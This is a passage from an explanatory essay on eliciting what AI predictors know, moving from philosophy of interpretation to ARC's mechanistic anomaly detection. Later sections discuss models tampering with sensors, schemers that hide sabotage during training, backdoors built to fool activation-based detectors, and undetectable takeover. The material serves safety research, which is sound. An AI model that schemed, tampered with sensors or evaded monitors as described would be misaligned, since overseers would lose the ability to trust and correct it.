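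Christiano and colleagues also give a reason for hope. Suppose aliens simulating our universe gave us the code. Working out the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but we could watch the simulation run and look for ourselves in it. Once we found the right correspondence between the simulation and our world, it might be obvious that it was right. The researchers didn't want to depend on this. They wanted to describe how people would recognize the correct correspondence for any model, but they had no such description.

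### Letting the question decide

The owner could choose a grain to suit the question instead of looking for the best one. "Is the diamond in the vault?" divides situations into two groups, so a description is fine enough if it can express that division. Any finer description can too, and a coarser one that leaves the diamond out isn't evidence that the predictor lacks the fact. Someone who describes the greenhouse network with two cells needs a finer description to say whether it knows that the reading is even.

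This makes much of the dependence on grain harmless, but it doesn't show that the network uses the fact. The finest description would also express the answer to a question about the encrypted message. Somebody also has to translate the question from human words into the network's cells, which is ontology identification again. Some of what the predictor registers may be so unfamiliar that nobody would think to ask about it.

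Marr's levels of analysis sort questions about a system by type. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. An account of the greenhouse network as a temperature controller doesn't compete with an account of its weights, because they are at different levels. A claim about what a network knows would belong mainly to the algorithmic level, since it concerns what the network represents and uses.

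But Marr's levels don't determine how finely to describe a network. "Simulate every atom" and "track every solid object" are both algorithms, and the second could be a coarser version of the first. Even at a given degree of detail, more than one algorithm can fit a network, as with the network that fits both algorithms for XOR.

Explanatory pluralism works well for nested descriptions, because a reading of 3 is also a low reading and we can accept both. It works less well for knowledge, because we can consistently say that the network knows F on the fine description and not on the coarse one, but that doesn't settle whether the vault's owner should carry out a plan. A pluralist also needs some way to reject bad descriptions, or every union of cells would count as something the network knows.

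### Dennett's real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Daniel Dennett (1991) proposes a test by which a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. Take a picture of 900 dots that shows five black bars on a white background, with some dots the wrong color. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Saying "five bars" and listing the exceptions may take fewer. This description is still shorter if a quarter of the dots are wrong, because the exceptions take about 735 bits, but not if half are.

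In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On one, whether someone has a belief is a matter of internal fact, like whether they have a virus, and on the other it depends on interpretation, like whether they have style or talent. In *Real Patterns* he defends a position between them. If we say that someone believes a brick is coming, we can predict with very little effort that they will duck, while making that prediction by tracing light and nerve signals would be hopeless. Dennett argues that this difference in effort shows that there is a real pattern, even if nothing in the brain looks like a sentence about a brick.

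A computer built inside the Game of Life could play chess. By one estimate, it would need a grid of about 10 trillion squares. Someone who recognizes that it is playing chess can guess its next move without calculating what each square will do. The squares, the gliders, the machine's symbols and the chess moves are all real patterns at different levels of detail, and each is useful for prediction.

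The test rules out most unions of cells. If the network only controls a heater, "the reading is even" saves nothing. But more than one description can pass. In Dennett's example, Jones predicts the next dot with a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern with fewer errors. Both make money by betting on their predictions. Dennett thinks the choice between them depends on practical matters, such as how dangerous mistakes are and how much effort one can spare.

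Dennett's harder case is a woman called Ella. Brown and Jones interpret her beliefs and desires differently, and over many years their predictions succeed about equally often. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones doesn't. If she does, Jones can count it as one of his expected errors, just as Brown does when he wrongly predicts what she orders for dinner. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives her real beliefs.

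For the vault, this would mean that if thefts are rare, an account without the diamond could have as good a record as one with it, with forecasts involving theft treated as noise. But the owner has a reason to reject that account, because missing a theft is the worst mistake. The account that gets the thefts right is better by Dennett's own standard, which includes the danger of errors.

Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behavior is also there, more clearly, in the structure of the brain. Dennett replies that order can come from many small details that happen to add up, with no tidy process behind it. Researchers can look inside a neural network to see which is the case. Dennett grants that a close look at Ella in her last moments would favor Brown, but says that this means leaving the level at which Brown and Jones were working. Interpretability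 researchers leave that level deliberately, so accounts that fit the behavior equally well need not worry them as much as accounts that still fit equally well after they look inside.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* objects that Dennett's approach attributes beliefs too easily, even to thermostats. It proposes attributing thoughts and wants only where doing so unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. The heater network would fail this test, because "the reading is low" already covers everything it does. The vault's predictor might pass. If one internal quantity explained its forecasts of the hammer blow, a jeweler's inspection and what falls out of a robber's bag, "it knows the diamond is gone" would unify them.

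### Rabbits and rabbit parts

W. V. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. "Rabbit" fits, but "stage of a rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" fit equally well, because wherever one is present, so are the others. *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge* quotes a passage in which the linguist chooses "rabbit" by assuming that the speakers are enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and none for their stages or parts. Quine thought that nothing further makes the choice correct, a view known as the indeterminacy of translation. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), a blog post, quotes him as saying that whether two expressions have the same meaning is settled only as far as people's dispositions to speak settle it.

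The three translations of "gavagai" are true in the same situations, so they correspond to the same union of cells and the cell picture can't distinguish them. The vault's owner needn't care, because if undetached diamond parts are on the pedestal, so is the diamond. Donald Davidson thought indeterminacy was generally this mild. He compared rival translations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thought the comparison was flawed, because interpretations like Brown's and Jones's can lead to different predictions.

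Quine limited the evidence for translation to what people are disposed to say. Researchers can also see a network's internals, but these alone don't determine the translation, because an unrestricted alignment map can match almost any algorithm to a network.

Putnam argued that even if we knew all the true sentences of a theory, we could still match its words to things in many ways that keep the sentences true. Someone who trains a reporter on people's answers has a similar problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* discusses Putnam's argument and David Lewis's reply, known as reference magnetism. Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, and that words tend to refer to the natural ones. He left it largely to science to find out which those are.

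### Variables that survive translation

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from Quine's problem and look for variables that any two models of the same environment must share. Their theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models include both observable quantities and hidden ones, called latents. Neither agent knows the other's latents.

To see how it works, put two thermometers in the greenhouse, each showing a reading from 1 to 8. On cold days, each independently shows a random reading from 1 to 4, and on warm days from 5 to 8. Alice's latent is whether the day is cold or warm. The theorem uses three conditions:

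- Agreement on observables: Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to every pair of readings.
- Mediation: once we know the latent, one reading tells us nothing more about the other. Both agents' latents must satisfy this, which means that each fully explains the connection between the readings.
- Redundancy: either reading alone is enough to work out the latent.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Alice's latent is natural because a cold day explains why both readings are low, and either reading shows whether the day is cold. According to the theorem, given agreement and mediation, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. Since Alice's latent is natural, "the day is cold" can be expressed in terms of Bob's cells.

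Bob's latent mediates between the two readings, so it must contain any information they share. If Alice's latent is redundant, both readings contain its value, so Bob's latent must contain it too. Redundancy is also necessary for this. Bob could use either reading as his latent, since each trivially explains the connection between the two, and Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if each reading determines it. For example, "the first reading is even" fails because Bob can't tell whether it is true if his latent is the second reading.

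Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose instead that the second thermometer is equally likely to show the same reading as the first or the next one up, with 1 following 8. The two readings are closely related. A 2 on the second thermometer could go with a 1 or a 2 on the first, a 3 with a 2 or a 3, and so on around the circle. Any quantity that each reading determines on its own must therefore have the same value for all eight readings, so it can't explain why the two are related.

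Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. In simplified form,

uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's ≤ m + 2r

where m measures how far Bob's latent falls short of mediation and r how far Alice's falls short of redundancy, both in bits. If each thermometer is on the wrong side of the middle on 1 percent of days, r is about 0.08, and Bob's latent leaves at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about whether the day is cold. If the error rate is 11 percent, the limit is a full bit. Since "cold or warm" only contains one bit, the theorem then guarantees nothing.

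Their examples include the temperature of a gas and the bias of a die. We can estimate the temperature from any sizeable part of the gas, and once we know it, distant parts are nearly independent. Similarly, the first 500 rolls of the die and the next 500 give nearly the same estimate of its bias, and once we know the bias, the two sets of rolls are independent.

### Do trained networks have natural latents?

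Nobody has shown that trained networks meet these conditions in general, and Wentworth and Lorell report no test on one. They argue that systems with limited capacity should tend to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the observables. They also cite signs that concepts converge in practice, such as children learning new words from a few examples and researchers sometimes being able to merge separately trained networks. This makes the idea plausible but doesn't show that any particular variable in a network satisfies mediation and redundancy.

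Mediation is the easier condition to meet. If a network predicts X2 from X1 and all its computation passes through one layer, then under the network's predictions, X2 depends on X1 only through that layer's activations. If a natural latent exists, the activations must therefore determine its value. But this result is nearly trivial when the layer maps different inputs to different activations, because the activations then determine every function of X1, and redundancy makes the natural latent one of those functions.

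The theorem is more informative about coarse descriptions. Any grouping of the activations that preserves the predictions must still be able to express the natural latent, and a person who predicts the same observables with a different model will have that latent too. Someone still has to find out which internal states correspond to it.

*What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* describes problems like the vault as one of the main intended uses of this line of research, but the vault is a hard case for the theorem. Agreement on observables can fail when a plan is too complicated for people to follow, because they and the predictor may expect the camera to show different things. Redundancy also fails after a hidden theft. If the observables are two stretches of the video, neither shows that the diamond on the pedestal is a fake, so the diamond's position is not a natural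 latent, though the pedestal's appearance could be. To make the diamond's position natural, the owner would need observations that each reveal it separately, such as the result of the hammer blow and the contents of the robber's bag.

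## Does a definition of model knowledge need a single best explanation?

Gate counts, description lengths and causal scores all left ties, or made the winner depend on a choice that somebody has to make. A definition of knowledge that refers to "the best explanation" has the same problem. But a definition can refer to explanations without choosing one. There are at least four ways to state it:

- Best: a network knows F if the best explanation of its predictions relies on F.
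- Any: it knows F if at least one good explanation relies on F.
- Every: it knows F if all good explanations rely on F.
- Weighted: each good explanation gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the network knows F to the degree given by the total weight of the explanations that rely on F.

A good explanation here is one that passes whatever tests people have agreed on, such as matching the network's outputs under a stated set of swaps.

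### Four rules and one XOR network

The showcase XOR network that Méloux and colleagues trained is a convenient test, because algorithms A and B both passed every swap on it. A's intermediate values are "x or y" and "x and y". B's are "x and not y" and "y and not x". If we write each input as two digits, with x first, these values sort the four inputs into different cells:

Cells of A: {00}, {01, 10}, {11}

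Cells of B: {00, 11}, {01}, {10}

For simplicity, suppose that an explanation relies on every fact its intermediate values can express, meaning every union of its cells. Each algorithm then covers eight of the 16 possible propositions about the inputs. The algorithms share only four of these, and two are trivial because one is always true and the other always false. The other two are "exactly one input is on", which is the XOR value, and its negation.

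| Does the network know whether... | Best, if A wins | Best, if B wins | Any | Every | Weighted, with 2/3 on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly one input is on | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| both inputs are on | yes | no | yes | no | 2/3 |
| only x is on | no | yes | yes | no | 1/3 |
| x is on | no | no | no | no | 0 |

The best rule gives no answer about "both inputs are on" until someone decides whether negations cost anything.

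Under the any rule, the network knows whether both inputs are on and whether only x is on, but not whether x is on. This is odd, because x is on exactly when both inputs are on or only x is on. Adding that a network knows whatever follows from the facts it knows would repair this, but A's cells and B's cells together separate all four inputs, so the network would then know everything about the inputs. With an unrestricted alignment map, every algorithm that gives the right outputs fits, so the any rule attributes knowledge of nearly everything to every network.

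The every rule has no such gap, because if both algorithms express each of several facts, both also express any combination of them. But on this network, only the output counts as known under this rule. Accepting another explanation as good can remove facts from the list of what a network knows but never add any, so one dubious explanation can make a network appear to know very little.

Still, the every rule sometimes leaves more than that. In the XOR network from Méloux and colleagues' appendix, every formula that fits computes whether both inputs are on. So under the rule, at least if we consider only those formulas, the network knows whether both inputs are on, and we don't have to choose a best formula or mapping.

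The weighted rule avoids all-or-nothing answers, but someone has to choose the weights. If each extra gate halves an explanation's weight, A with four gates gets 2/3 and B with five gets 1/3. If negations don't count as gates, each gets 1/2. If someone then adds three more versions of A, each with a redundant step, and weights all five explanations equally, the weight on "both inputs are on" rises from 1/2 to 4/5, although the network hasn't changed. The weighted rule therefore needs a test for when two explanations are the same.

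The weights are also not the network's confidence. "Both on" and "only x on" are mutually exclusive and cover every case in which x is on, so confidences of 2/3 and 1/3 would make the network certain that x is on. But the rule gives "x is on" a weight of 0. A weight of 2/3 could express a researcher's uncertainty about which algorithm the network runs, but that assumes it runs only one.

The choice between rules depends partly on which mistake is worse. Someone who wants to rely on the vault's predictor to know about thefts should use the every rule, since it credits the predictor only with what no good explanation disputes. Someone who wants warnings would rather act if even one good explanation mentions a theft.

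### Scoring a forecast by the explanation that covers it least

Christiano's 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center applies a cautious rule of this kind to single forecasts instead of facts. When the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond, there may be many possible reasons, some of them bad, and nobody can tell which. Christiano assumes only that the people who prepared the training situations can limit how often bad reasons were at work, and they choose a number ε larger than the share of cases where this happened.

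In his simplest case, N separate reasons account for the training behavior, with probabilities p1 to pN. A sub-explanation S keeps some of the reasons and drops the others. It is "plausibly good" if

(sum of p for the reasons in S) ≥ (1 − ε) × (p1 + p2 + … + pN)

The rule scores a new input by the smallest share of the forecast that any plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for. If the score is low, some explanation of the training behavior doesn't cover this case, and that explanation may well be the complete set of good reasons. The owner therefore treats the forecast as suspect.

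Suppose the diamond looked safe in training for one of three reasons. In 70 percent of cases nobody came near the vault, in 25 percent someone tried the door and the lock held, and in 5 percent the camera had frozen on an old picture.

| Reasons kept | Share of the training behavior | Plausibly good at ε = 0.06? | Plausibly good at ε = 0.30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no visitor, lock held, frozen camera | 100% | yes | yes |
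| no visitor, lock held | 95% | yes | yes |
| no visitor, frozen camera | 75% | no | yes |
| no visitor | 70% | no | yes |
| lock held, frozen camera | 30% | no | no |

With ε at 0.06, a forecast that depends on a frozen camera scores 0, because the sub-explanation that leaves out the frozen camera is plausibly good and accounts for none of that forecast. Forecasts in which nobody comes or the lock holds score 1. With ε at 0.30, the sub-explanation containing only "no visitor" is plausibly good, so the rule also flags forecasts in which the lock holds. In this simple setting, the rule flags a reason exactly when its share is no larger than ε. With ε at 0.04, the rule would not flag the frozen camera, so ε has to exceed the true share of bad reasons.

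The owner never has to choose between the sub-explanations, but the rule starts from one full explanation, and the result depends on how that explanation divides up the behavior. If another full explanation merged the lock and the frozen camera into a single reason, "something happened but the picture stayed the same", that reason would have a share of 30 percent. With ε at 0.06, the rule would then flag neither the lock nor the frozen camera. If another split "no visitor" into 14 kinds of quiet night with 5 percent each, the rule would flag all 14. The cautious response would be to apply the rule to every good full explanation and keep the lowest score, though this would produce more false alarms.

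Christiano describes how false alarms can occur even without rival explanations. Suppose ε is one in a billion, and a billion equally important factors keep the diamond looking the same. An ordinary forecast that depends on just one of them then looks no different from tampering. He considers this problem mild because people could prepare cleaner training data and lower ε, or ask the system for plans whose reasons are distributed more like those in training.

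The rule also requires a limit on what counts as a sub-explanation. Christiano wants choosing one to be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can sort individual cases arbitrarily. If "all the reasons, except on this particular input" were allowed, leaving out one input would barely weaken the explanation, and the rule could flag any input.

Christiano's most serious worry is that the rule may flag a clever new defense as readily as it flags tampering. His suggested remedy uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. The sub-explanation must still cover the training behavior, in which the two sensors agree, and it must also explain each sensor's reading separately on the new input. The score measures how well the sub-explanation explains their agreement.

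When a defense works, it keeps the diamond safe, and the safe diamond causes both sensor readings. A sub-explanation that covers the training data has to include the link from the diamond to the agreement between sensors. To explain the readings on the new input, it also has to include the link from the defense to the diamond. Together these links explain the agreement, so the score stays high. When a robber tampers with both sensors, a sub-explanation can include the tampering as a cause of each reading but not of their agreement. The score then falls, and the rule flags the plan. Christiano thought this looked plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but set it aside until he knew more about how explanations would work.

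### Is the link to knowledge true by definition?

Ramana Kumar called the approach unfalsifiable. In a counterexample, the predictor would have to correctly forecast a safe-looking diamond, "know" that the diamond is not safe, and still make the forecast for the usual reason. But he argued that if the predictor knows about the theft, the usual explanation doesn't apply, so no such case can exist. It seemed to Kumar that Christiano had simply defined "the predictor knows P" to mean that some mechanistic explanation of its outputs starts from P in its model of the world, which is close to the any rule.

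Christiano replied that the plan could fail in many places. Researchers might find no suitable notion of explanation, no way to test whether an explanation applies to an input, no limit on sub-explanations that keeps false alarms rare, or no efficient way to find explanations at all. He agreed that the plan also depends on a vaguer philosophical claim. In his words, the model "doesn't know that something weird is happening on this input" if "every small heuristic argument that explains the model behavior on the training set" covers that input too. (Heuristic arguments were one of his candidates for a notion of explanation.)

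He denied that this is a matter of definition. People can look for cases in which they would judge that a model knows the difference between two mechanisms, but no heuristic argument distinguishes them. They can also avoid the word "know" and look for a plausible case in which training produces a model that carries out a complicated plan to tamper with sensors, and no argument distinguishes this from normal operation. If researchers solve the other problems, they can also run experiments. He thought the objection was only that the third step of a plan is hard to judge before the first is finished.

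The reply works as long as "know" keeps its everyday meaning, which gives us something to check the claim against. Turning the claim into a definition removes that check, and Kumar's objection then applies in full. The claim is also hard to test today, because "small" and "heuristic argument" have no agreed definitions. But the claim covers all small arguments that fit the training data, not a best one, and a single argument that fails on the new input is enough to raise an alarm.

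### Obstacles that a former ARC researcher describes

David Matolcsi, who worked on this agenda at ARC, lists several difficulties in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. The title refers to the general task of noticing when a model produces an output by an unusual mechanism. He imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and a loyal AI system that shoots them down with its own swarm, so that the diamond drops back into place. He finds it hard to believe that any boundary could class tampering as anomalous and this defense as normal. Others at ARC agreed that outlandish cases would cause false alarms. Matolcsi suspects that even a slightly different drilling machine would cause one, though he doubts that the disagreement means much while nobody has an algorithm.

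He also doubts that the rule would catch a schemer, a model that behaves well in training only because this helps it gain power later. When such a model betrays its owners, it is arguably acting for its usual reason. Christiano answered a similar worry in a 2022 comment. Suppose the model decides on every input whether to tell the truth or turn on people, and in training always chooses to tell the truth. A sub-explanation can replace that decision with the fixed answer "tell the truth" and still account for the training behavior. It doesn't account for a later lie, so the rule flags the lie.

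That answer covers the simple case, but it assumes that the model never acted on the other decision in training, or did so too rarely to matter. Matolcsi points out that a schemer might already have committed small acts of sabotage that nobody noticed. If these made up more than a fraction ε of the training behavior, the fixed answer would no longer be plausibly good.

ARC often studied an easier problem, safe distillation, in which anomalies are clearly defined. A slow model T is trustworthy, and a faster model U has learned to give the same answers but might be a schemer. An anomaly is any input on which U departs from what T would do, and the task is to detect it in about the time U takes, without running T. This definition doesn't require choosing a best explanation of U. But Matolcsi expects little from matching parts of U with parts of T. If U were a neural network that plays chess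 and T an exhaustive search through all possible continuations, he can't imagine which activations in the network would correspond to which parts of the search.

For the general problem, Matolcsi describes a later ARC proposal that relies on tampering being fragile. Suppose we delete half of the system's actions. If it was honestly defending the diamond, the cameras may show an empty pedestal, but they will agree. If it was tampering with the cameras, one may show the diamond and another may not. Matolcsi finds the idea clever but has several doubts. There are exponentially many subsets of actions to try. If a system hires people to do the tampering, the hiring either happens or doesn't, so deleting parts of its plan may reveal nothing. And if a robber is also attacking the cameras, deleting half of an honest defense would leave half of them unprotected, and the honest system would look as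 if it had tampered. He is more worried that nobody knows what the algorithms would look like.

### Experiments on detecting unusual mechanisms

Researchers have tried to detect unusual mechanisms without a formal notion of explanation. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used question sets from Mallen and colleagues (2024) to train two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it mentions Bob. They then built detectors from Alice examples only, so the detectors had to recognize Bob's way of answering without any examples of it.

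In the original question sets, a detector could succeed just by detecting that the name was not Alice. The researchers therefore used 16 names for each type. The detectors were given four Alice-type names on easy questions, then tested with 12 other names of each type on hard questions. Detection got worse on most tasks, which suggests that the detectors had been relying on the name.

Most detectors measured how unusual a model's activations were compared with its activations on the trusted examples. The table gives the chance that a detector rates a Bob question as more anomalous than an Alice question, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best scores come from choosing the most successful detector after seeing the results.

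| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. Some of the failures are weak evidence about detection, because Llama never learned to treat the two characters differently on certain tasks. It did learn this distinction on the population and sentiment tasks, but detection was poor there too. The population questions were also flawed because the right answer was always "true" for the trusted Alice examples and never "true" for the Alice examples in the test.

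Detectors may be able to tell mechanisms apart even when the outputs match. The detector with the highest average score on Mistral reached 0.86 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.84 where they differ, though Bob's type of name might explain part of this. The detectors also largely agreed with one another. Scores from one common activation-based method had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a second and 0.99 with those of a detector that counted unfamiliar sparse-autoencoder latents, so the choice of features made little difference to which cases were easy.

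Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look for abnormal answers by making many copies of a network with slightly altered weights. For each copy, they record the error on a set of trusted examples and how far the copy's answer to a new input departs from the original network's. If the two rise and fall together, the new answer depends on the same weights as the trusted behavior. If they don't, nothing in the trusted set accounts for the answer, and the method flags it. The method doesn't use activations, because an attacker can train a model to make abnormal activations look normal.

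Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, the planted triggers that Christiano had proposed as a test case. On image models, their method averaged 0.93 on a rating of defenses, against 0.83 for the next best. On language models, it scored at least 0.98 for several kinds of backdoor, on the same scale as the table above, even in models built to fool detectors that read activations. They argue that a hidden mechanism has to use weights that can change without disturbing normal behavior, because otherwise ordinary testing would reveal it.

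These results are much stronger than those on the quirky models, but a planted trigger may be easier to separate from normal behavior than a theft that a predictor has worked out. The method doesn't need an explicit explanation, so it doesn't have to choose among rival ones. It may still have the same problem with new defenses, because in preliminary tests it also flagged images unlike the training data, and unfamiliar inputs can be harmless.

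### ARC's later work

ARC now puts less weight on detecting anomalies. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 ARC post giving one researcher's own views, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. He writes that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the topic is "mostly on the back burner", though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

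The main plan is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic without waiting to see it happen. Researchers would watch for structure as it forms during training, use it to improve an estimate computed from the weights, and train the model to lower the estimated risk. They want the estimate to be mechanistic, which roughly means that it never assumes unseen cases resemble seen ones. For example, suppose someone wants to know what fraction of the numbers below 2^30 have an even number of prime factors, and 520 of the 1,000 they check do. Ordinary sampling would give an estimate of 52 percent. The mechanistic estimate in the post starts at one half and corrects only for the numbers checked, so it stays at almost exactly 50 percent. If that turns out to be wrong, ARC expects there to be a reason that someone could find and add to the estimate.

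An explanation in this plan has to produce accurate estimates with a reasonable amount of computation. Two different explanations that do this would serve equally well, so the explanation doesn't have to be unique. But an estimate of a probability doesn't describe what the model knows.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes two bets, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. He thinks the first is very likely true and the second is less likely than not. ARC can't yet explain the simplest networks to its own standard. He puts its chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent.

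Christiano told a reader that when a chess program isn't trying to win a game, the method would give a lower estimate of its chance of winning, but would never report that it isn't trying. Similarly, one could estimate the chance that an investigation of an incident would find something terrible, and the estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over. This wouldn't catch a takeover that no investigation could notice, which is the vault problem again.

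For that case he still hopes to refer to the diamond as whatever causes certain regularities in people's observations. He says ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently, because the main obstacle will probably be finding explanations at all. He has some thoughts about why the idea should work, but calls them "far from a complete story".
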